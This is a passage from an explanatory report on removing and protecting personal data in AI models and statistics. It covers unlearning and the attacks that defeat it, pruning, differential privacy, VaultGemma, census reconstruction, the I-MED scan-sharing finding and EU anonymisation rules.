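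Separation is more practical in fine-tuning. A low-rank adapter leaves the original parameters fixed and stores the changes in a small additional file. The adapter adds the product of two smaller grids, B and A, to a grid of the model's parameters, W, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 parameters together, or 0.8 per cent as many.

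A hospital that trained only an adapter on its patients' records could delete the adapter, remove Nerida's record from the training data and train a new adapter from the same base model. This is the closest a model comes to the separate stores at the ABS. It works only for data used to train the adapter, so it could not remove a news story that was already in the base model's corpus.

### Approximate unlearning

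Approximate unlearning aims to achieve the same result as retraining with much less computation. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, changing the parameters so that the model is less likely to predict Nerida's details. This can also damage the model's predictions on other text, so most versions include a term that keeps those predictions close to what they were.

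Hu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on models that had learned the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented Canadians. After one form of gradient ascent, a model with 7 billion parameters produced nonsense when asked about the postcodes it was meant to forget, which counts as complete forgetting by the usual measure.

The researchers then gave the model the start of each answer and chose the least probable letter or digit at each position, instead of the most probable. This recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcodes. The reversed training had made the right characters so improbable that they ranked last. A model that had never seen the postcodes would not be expected to rank the right characters last.

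That figure comes from only five people's postcodes, and the score gives credit for each correct character. Even so, a similar pattern appeared with all four kinds of detail and with a second model.

Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know". The researchers tested it by limiting the model's output to characters that could be part of a valid answer and picking the most probable. An error of 0 per cent means every answer was right.

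| Forgotten detail | Error when asked directly | Error with the choice restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The model refused to answer but still contained most of the answers. A gentler variant of gradient ascent resisted the attacks better, although a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes and insurance numbers than random guessing did. All these attacks require token probabilities, and the researchers also knew the wording of the original answers. Unlearning therefore protects data better in a hosted model that returns only text than in one that people can download.

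Unlearning that appears to work in one language can also fail in another. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed facts about invented authors from Meta's Llama 3 in English, then used a statistical test to check whether the model behaved like one that had never learned them. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. When they removed the facts in Hindi instead, the forgetting did not carry over consistently to other languages.

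The test measures a difference in behaviour, not the number of correct answers, so the failure doesn't mean that a Hindi speaker could always get the facts. But a developer that checked only in English would have concluded that the method had worked. In English, it was the only one of seven methods that passed the test, and it kept the model almost as useful as before. Plain gradient ascent failed the test and reduced the model's usefulness score to zero.

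### Resetting and pruning neurons

Boutet and Magnana's method, SANI, resets half of the neurons (the small units that make up a model) in the model's last layer. They expect this layer to hold fine detail and earlier layers to hold more general knowledge. SANI then trains the model further to restore its abilities, leaving listed identifiers out of the penalty, as in the method at the end of the previous section.

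They tried this on two small models, each with a little over 100 million parameters, that had been fine-tuned with 64 passes over 928 hospital discharge summaries. After another 13 passes, which took about 20 per cent of the original fine-tuning computation, the model that fills in blanks produced almost no identifiers and predicted other words as well as before. Results for the text-generating model were similar, though its predictions were less accurate.

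In a separate test on confidential terms from a collection of books, one pass reduced the number of times a model produced them from 470,000 to 60,000, and a second reduced it to 30,000. However, the model produced the rarest terms slightly more often than before. The proposed explanation is that removing the common terms leaves fewer words to choose from, much as removing "quilty" makes "quinn" more likely. Such rare terms could include details that identify a single patient.

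Boutet and Magnana counted what the models produced in ordinary use. They did not search the probabilities for hidden answers, which Hu and colleagues did. The repair also trains on the original records, so the hospital must keep the raw data until the repair is finished. The method is therefore a poor fit for an organisation that has already destroyed the names.

Pruning switches off selected neurons without retraining the model. The difficulty is finding neurons that respond to a person's name without also removing those that handle medicine or law. Shaaban and Elmahallawy do this in four steps:

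1. They train a second version of the model on the same records, with surrogates and placeholders instead of real details.
2. They find records for which the first version can pick out the real name, and measure how far its internal representation of each record is from the second version's representation without names.
3. They estimate how much each neuron adds to that distance, once with the real details in the text and once with placeholders such as [FIRSTNAME].
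4. They switch off the neurons that add much more when the real details are present.

If a neuron adds C₁ with the real details and C₂ with placeholders, its score is approximately

```
score = (C₁ − C₂) / (|C₁| + |C₂|)
```

A neuron that adds 0.08 with the details and 0.02 without them scores 0.6. One that adds 0.50 with them and 0.46 without them scores only about 0.04, since it responds to nearly everything. Dividing the difference by the total keeps the most active neurons from dominating the ranking.

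The best results came from a Google model with 2 billion parameters. With 1.6 per cent of its neurons switched off, an attacker extracted 59 names instead of 474 on invented texts, and 9 instead of 126 on court cases. When the same number of neurons were switched off at random, the attacker extracted 489 and 80 names. The model's perplexity on new text fell by about 15 per cent for the invented texts and rose by about 16 per cent for the court cases, so it remained usable.

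The trade-off was worse on other data and models. With customer reviews, the same model could still pick the right name from 50 candidates in 44 per cent of cases, down from 56 per cent. A smaller Llama model lost most of its ability to pick out names from court cases, but its perplexity rose fivefold.

Pruning also didn't delete the data the way the ABS deletes a name. The best model still produced 59 names, and leaks of places and organisations hardly changed, because the researchers had looked only for neurons that respond to people's names. They didn't test attacks by someone who has the model's parameters, and they warn that removed details may resurface if someone fine-tunes the model or stores its parameters at lower precision. Pruning can reduce leaks from a hosted model while the developer prepares a replacement, but it gives the developer only weak grounds for telling Nerida that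 her data is gone.

### What developers do and what regulators have ordered

In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the commitments cover clearer explanations of training and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepted that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem.

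Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports, for example, that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and that Apple agreed to document its safety measures and the filters that exclude data from training. These steps may help Nerida find out how a company uses her data or keep it out of a future corpus, but neither changes a model that already exists. The ICO acknowledged that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for complying with the law and said it was raising the matter with the government.

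Regulators in the United States have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The commission ordered the consultancy to delete any algorithms derived wholly or partly from that data. Its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, gave the company 90 days to delete models developed with illegally collected user data.

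An order like this is closer to the census deadline than any form of unlearning is, because the company destroys the model file and nobody has to prove what the model had memorised. It works best when the company holds the only copy and built the model largely from the disputed data. Deleting a general-purpose model over one news story would be disproportionate, and would not remove copies other people had downloaded.

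The commission may also be using the remedy less. Law360 reported that the commission's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas did not require them to delete any data. On the day the commission released the settlement, Commissioner Meador said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem".

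## Adding noise to limit what one person's data can reveal

Storing names separately does not prevent readers of published tables from identifying people, so agencies also change the data before release. After concluding that its older methods for doing this had failed, the US Census Bureau added random noise for the 2020 census under a mathematical rule called differential privacy. AI developers can also apply this rule when training models.

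### Rebuilding the 2010 US census from its tables

The US Census Bureau used codes instead of names and addresses in its 2010 files of census answers. It also swapped the locations of some similar households before releasing more than 150 billion statistics, many of them about single census blocks, where sometimes only one person lives.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. This is easy for one block in South Dakota that has a single resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining these facts gives a record that appears in none of the tables. For larger blocks, the team treated each published count as an equation and had software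 search for a set of records that satisfied them all.

They used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 per cent of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables, with most adult ages grouped in bands. An attacker can therefore be sure, without seeing the Bureau's swapped file, that these records match it. Swapping had changed little, since 96.4 per cent of records in that file agreed with the original answers.

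The rebuilt records have no names, but an attacker can match them by block, sex and age to a list that includes names, and so learn each person's race and ethnicity. The team tried this with commercial databases from around 2010 and with a more accurate list taken from the census.

Critics replied that guessing would be nearly as accurate. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated that a random age and sex would match somebody on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 per cent, not far below the 46.48 per cent the Bureau first reported. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that predicting a block's majority race is the kind of inference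 census data is meant to support. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables.

Muralidhar's objection fails for the blocks with only one solution, and across the whole country at most 20.1 per cent of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file. The objection about guessing is stronger. The later paper by Abowd and colleagues found that, for the population as a whole, the reconstruction used with the commercial list was right 41.2 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right 45.9 per cent.

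But that guess is usually wrong for people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million people in the single-solution blocks who had a less common race or ethnicity and were the only person of their sex and age band. With the commercial list, the reconstruction was correct for 95.4 per cent of those it matched. Guessing the most common answer was correct for 3.3 per cent, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up for 20.9 per cent. An attacker with the accurate list could match 2.4 million of the group and be correct for 2.3 million, but one with the commercial list would be correct for only 560,000.

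The tables did expose some people's own answers, though far fewer than the headline rates suggested. Researchers also disagree about whether this could hurt anyone. Ruggles and Van Riper pointed out that race and age are often available from public sources, and *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. Abowd and colleagues replied that the same method could reveal adopted children or same-sex marriages, but did not test this.

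### The noise in Australian census tables

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets people build their own census tables with an online tool called TableBuilder, which adds a small random error to each count. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes the tool's defences. The error stays within a fixed range, such as plus or minus two, and very small counts are shown as zero. The tool also gives the same error whenever the same people make up a count, so nobody learns more by repeating a query.

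An attacker can get around this by asking different questions with the same total. Suppose a region has 80 vets of 11 different ages. The attacker asks how many are under 40 and how many are 40 or over, then adds the answers to get 80 plus two errors. Splitting the vets into odd and even ages produces different groups, and therefore new errors, but the true total is still 80. There are 1,023 ways to split 11 ages into two groups.

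The errors cancel out in the average. If each whole-number error from −2 to 2 is equally likely, the total from one split has a standard deviation of 2. The average of 200 such totals has a standard deviation of 2/√200, or about 0.14, so it rounds to the right number about 99.96 per cent of the time. If Nerida Quilty is the region's only vet aged 55, the tool shows zero for that age. But the attacker can find the total with and without 55-year-olds, subtract, and get one.

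For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on an invented dataset rather than the real census. They queried it through software that ran the ABS algorithm with errors of up to two. With 400 queries for each value, they recovered all 107 counts they wanted, including six that the software had hidden. With 100 queries each, they recovered 104. Larger errors only slowed the attack. On a public extract of US census data with errors of up to five, they recovered 93.4 per cent of the counts with 500 queries per value.

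The ABS acknowledged the problem and told Asghar and Kaafar it would limit each user's queries, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and monitor usage logs. These measures make an attack harder, but the query limit would have to be very low to stop it, and malicious queries can look like ordinary research. Asghar and Kaafar showed that any noise with a fixed maximum eventually averages out. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries to resist the attack.

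### What differential privacy promises

In 2020, 96.7 per cent of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, gave their race as White alone. Anyone can therefore guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference about a person as a breach only when an attacker can make it because that person's record was in the data.

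Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith turned this idea into a formula in 2006. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as publishing a noisy table. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

```
Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ
```

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At an ε of 0.1, the probability can rise by about a tenth. At 1 it can rise 2.7-fold, and at 8 nearly 3,000-fold, so the guarantee is very weak when ε is large. Delta (δ) is a small amount by which the probability can exceed that limit, and a careful agency or developer sets it far below 1 divided by the number of records.

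Suppose an agency wants to publish how many people in Carrow Creek had a hip operation this year. The true count is 12, or 11 without Nerida. The agency draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, which gives noise of size x a probability density of (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). It chooses an ε of 1 and happens to publish 13. The density of that result is 0.184 if the true count is 12 and 0.068 if it is 11, a ratio of 2.7. Someone who knew which other people in town had had the operation, and thought Nerida equally likely to have had it or not, would now put the chance that she had at 73 per cent, the highest that any published figure could make it.

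The noise here has an average size of 1, which matters for a town with 12 operations but not for a city with 5,000. An ε of 0.1 would limit the attacker's confidence to 52.5 per cent but raise the average error to 10.

Each additional answer weakens the protection. Two answers with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2, so an agency must fix a total budget and divide it among the questions. Under this simple addition, dividing a total ε of 1 equally among 400 questions gives each answer an average error of 400. More careful accounting, with a small δ, lets the error grow only with the square root of the number of questions. The averaging attack fails because the agency adds enough noise to each answer to account for all the questions.

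The US Census Bureau had been discussing such a system since 2016, according to *Equitable differential privacy*. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 version to the 2010 data and repeated their attack with the commercial list, the attack's success rate among the most exposed group fell from 95.4 to 21.7 per cent, about the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households would have left the rate at 76.4 per cent.

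The noise reduces accuracy in small places. With ages grouped into bands, the share of rebuilt records that matched people's real answers fell to 8 per cent in blocks with fewer than ten people, but was still 76 per cent in blocks with 1,000 or more. Abowd and colleagues considered the tables accurate enough for drawing electoral districts, but Ruggles and Van Riper warned that the errors would make the data much less useful for social and health research.

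### Adding noise during training

A model is also something computed from records, so a developer can treat the finished parameters as the published result. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each training step:

1. The training program draws a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each one, showing how that example would change the parameters.
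2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, so that no example can have more than a fixed influence. This is known as clipping.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every parameter's total, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the parameters with the result.

In symbols, where g is one example's gradient, B the batch size and σ the noise multiplier:

```
clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)
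noisy gradient = (sum of clipped g + noise) / B
standard deviation of the noise for each parameter = σ × C
```

Suppose C is 1 and the news story about Nerida, full of unusual names, has a gradient of length 5. The program divides that gradient by 5 before adding it to the rest. Patterns that many examples share, such as grammar, add up across the batch and stand out from the noise, but a pull towards "Quilty" from a single example does not. Because of the noise, this kind of training needs very large batches. Separate software adds up the ε used across all the steps.

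Developers often use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than pre-training. This protects the fine-tuning records but not the people in the original corpus, whose details the model may already have memorised.

### What VaultGemma kept and lost

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with this method from the first step. At its release in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained entirely with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as its earlier model Gemma 2. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise multiplier was 0.61.

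To check for memorisation, the team ran the usual completion test on about a million samples from the training data, with prompts and answers of 50 tokens each. They found no matches, even when allowing for differences of up to 10 per cent. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. The test would not detect a model that reproduced only an email address, but the mathematical guarantee covers that case, within the limits of ε and δ.

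The loss of quality was large. These are scores out of 100 on three standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, no added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

Google's team compared the result to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Performance dropped most on trivia, which fits how the method works, since a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like a private detail.

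A model that fails to learn a fact may also make one up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had probably never seen the Wikipedia articles, scored 39.1 per cent.

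Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. GPT-J scored 32.9 per cent on articles about AI before fine-tuning and 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it scored 33.8 per cent with an ε of 16 and 31.6 per cent with an ε of 8, so the strictest version had apparently learned nothing useful from the new articles. The software's judgements often differed from those of human checkers, but the checkers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles. Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones.

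They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. With no noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even after 900 appearances. The thresholds would be different in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and VaultGemma evidently did learn some facts. But the experiment shows why the loss is hard to avoid. DP-SGD is meant to keep a model from learning about Nerida's hip operation, but it cannot distinguish her operation from a capital city that few pages mention, so it hinders the learning of both.

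### One person in many documents

In a census, each person has one record, so a guarantee that covers one record also covers one person. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units.

A standard result called group privacy gives the guarantee for someone whose data is in k sequences. Epsilon becomes k × ε, and delta becomes

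```
δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))
```

Suppose that a model trained without Nerida's data would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her email address in response to some prompt. This is the most that VaultGemma's published figures allow if her data is included:

| Sequences with her data | Combined ε | Highest chance of producing the address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a million |
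| 2 | 4 | 55 in a million |
| 4 | 8 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 7 | 14 | No limit |

A local news story is well protected if it appears once in the mixture, but if it appears seven times, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Once 13 or more sequences contain the same information, δ exceeds 1 and the formula rules nothing out. Nerida's work address therefore has no meaningful guarantee, because it appears in the footer of 200 pages on her clinic's website.

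These are worst-case limits, and real leaks may be far smaller. The memorisation test found no memorisation even though the mixture contained repeated documents, and a new analysis of the noise used in training might give a better limit for small groups. But a model trained this way also relies on repetition to learn anything specific, so the people whose details recur most have the least protection, as in ordinary training.

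A developer could give a stronger guarantee by treating all the data about one person as a single unit and clipping its combined influence. A hospital could do this with its patients' notes. A chatbot company could group conversations by account, which would protect the user but not other people the user mentions. For a web corpus, the developer would first need a file linking people to pages, and that file would itself be highly sensitive.

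### Synthetic records as a substitute

Another option is to train on synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared this with scrubbing and DP-SGD. They generated 5,000 records of fictional patients and added 100 more that each named a made-up medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". Each of these 100 records appeared between 1 and 64 times. After fine-tuning two open models on the records, they measured the probability each model assigned to the made-up name, both when completing the record and when answering a question about the patient.

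Scrubbing names and addresses gave little protection, because a medicine is not a direct identifier. DP-SGD with an ε of 8 protected the medicines well even at 64 copies, but the models predicted new records less accurately. Having GPT-5.5 rewrite each record first, with instructions to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient, also protected them at 64 copies, and it reduced accuracy less. Plain paraphrasing protected them less, because it could leave the made-up medicine in the new record.

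A rewriting model can probably detect a made-up word more easily than a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone, such as a small town and a job. Rewriting can also make records medically wrong. In the paper's example, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay ends up taking imatinib, a leukaemia drug. The tests measured how well models predicted records, so they might not reveal such errors. A hospital that used an outside company's model for the rewriting would also have to send that company the original notes.

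Rewriting also provides no formal guarantee, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could still detect whose records had gone into synthetic text. A developer can get a guarantee by training the generator with differential privacy, because its output has the same ε and δ. The US Census Bureau did something similar in 2020. It added noise to its statistics, built a full set of artificial records from them, and made the published tables from those records. Someone who repeats the 2010 attack on the new tables can recover only the artificial records.

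## Coded patient data in AI training, and what the law counts as personal

An organisation that wants to train AI on real patient records can also code them and control who receives them, much as the ABS does with census data. I-MED, Australia's largest medical imaging company, did this with millions of scans between 2020 and 2022 without telling the patients or asking for their consent. In July 2025, Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that the coded records were no longer personal information, so the Privacy Act's rules did not apply to them.

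### How I-MED prepared the scans

I-MED has 250 clinics and carries out more than 6 million procedures a year. It shared the records with Annalise.ai, a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai that built software to help radiologists read scans. According to the OAIC, Annalise.ai received fewer than 30 million studies and a similar number of written reports. A study covers one imaging session and may contain several images.

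Suppose Nerida Quilty had her hip X-rayed at an I-MED clinic in 2021. I-MED would have prepared her record in six steps before sharing it:

1. It separated the patient data from the rest of its records.
2. It scanned the records with text-recognition software.
3. It hashed the identifiers, using two techniques. These covered unique numbers such as patient IDs, and names, addresses and phone numbers.
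4. It moved dates to a random date within a set number of years.
5. It merged unusual values into large groups. A patient aged 103, for example, might go into a group for everyone over 90.
6. It removed any text in the pictures, including text near the edges, where imaging machines often print the patient's name.

Annalise.ai kept the data in a computing environment separate from I-MED's. Its contract required it to store the data securely and to tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. The contract also banned Annalise.ai from publishing the data, passing it on, or doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable.

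I-MED's date shifting was much stronger than that in the 2016 Medicare release, which left only 29 possibilities for each date. A two-year window would leave about 730. The OAIC did not publish the length of I-MED's window or say whether all of a patient's dates moved together, as they had in the Medicare files.

The hashing is harder to judge because the OAIC did not say publicly whether I-MED used a secret key. Without a key, a hash protects phone numbers no better than it protects names. Australian mobile numbers start with 04 and have eight more digits, so there are at most 100 million of them, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes.

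The written reports have the same problems as any other text. A radiologist might have written that Nerida hurt her hip when a horse kicked her at the Carrow Creek showgrounds. Hashing her name or changing the date would not remove that sentence.

The scheme has a counterpart to most of the census steps, but some are weaker:

| Step | The ABS | I-MED |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Stores names apart from answers | Shared no plain names, but kept the original records for its own use |
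| Code | Removes linkage codes before analysts get the data | Hashed the identifiers and apparently left the hashes in the shared files |
| Restrict | Researchers work on a system the ABS controls, and staff check every output | Annalise.ai held its own copy, under a contract |
| Destroy | Destroys names by a set date | The OAIC reported no date for deleting the shared copy |

### The Privacy Commissioner's finding

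The news site Crikey reported on the arrangement in September 2024, and the OAIC began asking the three companies questions the next day. If the records were personal information, I-MED could use them only for the purpose it had collected them for, unless the patients consented or an exception applied. The rules are stricter for health information, where any other purpose must be directly related to the original one.

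The case therefore depended on whether the patients were "reasonably identifiable". The test is objective and depends on who holds the information and how they use it. A regulator considers the cost, difficulty, practicality and likelihood of re-identification. If identifying someone is technically possible but so impractical that there is "almost no likelihood of it occurring", the information is generally not personal.

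Commissioner Carly Kind was satisfied that I-MED had reduced the risk to a sufficiently low level, though not to zero. Her office noted that I-MED had used the Five Safes and followed many practices endorsed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Annalise.ai had found a very small number of records that still contained personal information and reported them to I-MED. The companies then deleted or de-identified the material, and Kind considered these incidents relatively minor.

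OAIC staff also looked at samples of the scans and other data, which the companies had supplied, and found nothing that identified anyone. The OAIC did not publish the size of the samples, and a clean sample is limited evidence about such a large collection. If staff had checked 1,000 random records and found no identifiers, up to about 0.3 per cent of all the records, or 90,000 studies, could still plausibly have contained some.

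The OAIC itself set out limits to its finding. It never opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents. It warned that the case study was not an endorsement of I-MED's practices or an assurance that the company complied with the rest of the law. The OAIC can still investigate.

The finding also applies only while the data stays under similar controls. An OAIC spokesperson, quoted in CHOICE's *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, said that data that is de-identified under strict controls may no longer be de-identified if someone releases it publicly.

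### The argument over consent

I-MED's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025) welcomed the finding and said the company had followed best-practice frameworks from the OAIC and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *De-identified data and AI*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, recommended the case to businesses as a useful guide. It considered the contract crucial because it obliged Annalise.ai to report the records that de-identification had missed. This is an advantage over publishing the data, since a stranger who finds a name in published data has no duty to tell anyone.

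Critics were more concerned about the patients' lack of choice. Carter and Prictor (2024) wrote in *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans* that angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED. The consumer group CHOICE objected that businesses could profit from patients' scans without telling them, and cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Australians said companies should need their approval before using their data to train AI. Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics, told CHOICE that patients should be asked for consent, especially if the data might identify them, though he would agree to the use of his own de-identified data for non-commercial research.

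The Commissioner decided whether anyone could identify the patients, while the critics wanted patients to have a say in how companies use their scans. Australian law favours the company here, because once data is de-identified the privacy principles no longer apply and patients lose any right to refuse. The ABS also links census records without asking each person, but it turns down research projects meant for commercial gain, whereas I-MED was sharing records with a commercial venture that it partly owned.

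InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that I-MED now seeks permission to use scans for AI training, as does another imaging provider.

### Australian guidance for AI developers

The OAIC published guidance on training generative AI models in October 2024, while it was still looking into I-MED. In the guidance, the OAIC warns developers that they may not be allowed to use personal information even if it is public. It also says that collecting sensitive information, such as health information, generally requires consent.

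The I-MED finding left this advice unchanged. In her foreword to the report, Kind described training a model on large quantities of personal information as a high privacy risk. She told developers to plan for privacy from the start and take steps to remove or de-identify personal information in their training data. The finding therefore helps developers that have already de-identified their data well, but it does not give general permission to train on health records.

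The law may become stricter. Corrs Chambers Westgarth describe a proposal to widen the definition of personal information from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" them. The government has also agreed to consult further on making malicious re-identification a crime, which Parliament failed to legislate after the Medicare release.

### Whose viewpoint counts in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Coded records are hard to classify because the organisation that holds the key can identify people, but the organisation that receives the records may not be able to. The EU's highest court ruled on this in a case about a failed bank.

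In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took action over Banco Popular Español. It later collected comments from former shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

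Under the ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who holds it. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, when it knew who they were. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

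The case arose under a separate law for EU institutions, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. In one example, which is close to the I-MED case, a hospital sends patient-record extracts that don't identify anyone by themselves to an independent research institute. Because the institute decides for itself how to use the extracts, the test is whether the institute could identify the patients.

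The answer changes if the recipient works on the hospital's behalf, because the EDPB then judges the data from the viewpoint of the hospital, which knows who its patients are. Annalise.ai might not have counted as independent, since I-MED partly owned it and the two companies may have decided together what the training was for.

### I-MED's records under EU rules

I-MED would probably have had to tell patients in the EU that it was sharing their records, even if Annalise.ai could not have identified any of them. Under the SRB ruling, the duty to name recipients depends on what the clinic knows when it collects the data. This is the clearest difference from the Australian outcome, where de-identifying the records removed any need for notice. I-MED would also have needed a legal basis for anonymising the records, because the draft guidelines treat anonymisation as a use of personal data. Since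 these were health records, one of the GDPR's special exemptions would also have had to apply.

The EDPB would probably also have given the contract less weight. EU courts accept that people generally obey the law, so a legal ban on a method of re-identification can count as a barrier. The draft guidelines don't extend this reasoning to contracts, which the parties can change or ignore, so a contract may add to technical protection but cannot replace it.

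Regulators have not been entirely consistent on this point. EU competition law requires Google to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising it, and in May 2026 the EDPB commented on the plans in a letter. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts even though it considered the click data highly unique. But Talus (2026), the board's chair, wrote in the letter that its comments depended heavily on the context and might not be enough in other cases, so an AI developer would be taking a risk by relying on it.

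The draft guidelines offer three checks for whether data is anonymous:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to work out something specific about a person that they could not have learned from general knowledge or from data about the wider population.

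Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. I-MED's records would almost certainly fail the first check, because no two people have identical X-rays. Whether they were personal data would then depend on whether Annalise.ai could match a scan to a name, for example by reversing a hash or finding the same picture elsewhere. Under the guidelines, codes that someone can easily reverse are a clear sign of personal data, so hashing without a secret key could have been enough to make the records personal.

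### Whether the model contains personal data

The OAIC inquired into the records that I-MED shared, how it shared them and how it had de-identified them, but did not test what Annalise.ai's software had retained from them. This matters because the finding relied partly on the records staying in a secure environment, but the software left that environment. CHOICE reports that the product has approval in more than 40 countries.

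The risk is probably much lower than with a chatbot. The software reads a new chest X-ray and points out signs of disease, so users can't ask it to continue a patient's report. The identifiers were also hashed before training. Someone with the parameters might be able to learn more, but the OAIC's report contains no evidence either way.

TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a briefing that officials at Australia's medical device regulator wrote for the health minister in November 2024. They explained that software must protect the privacy of data where relevant, but that the rules on medical devices don't cover how a company obtains or shares its data, which they left to privacy law and clinical practice.

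In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or by querying it, is insignificant. Regulators must judge each model on the evidence. GPT-J would have trouble meeting this standard, since it writes out real Enron addresses when given a blank email header.

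The no-inference check in the 2026 guidelines helps separate memorised details from general knowledge. Much like differential privacy, it compares what someone could infer from a dataset with what they could infer from a version without a given person's records. The EDPB describes a bank that learns from anonymised loan histories which kinds of customer tend to default, then applies this to a new applicant. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but that does not make the loan histories personal. By the same reasoning, software that finds a tumour in a new patient's scan reveals nothing about the patients whose scans trained it.

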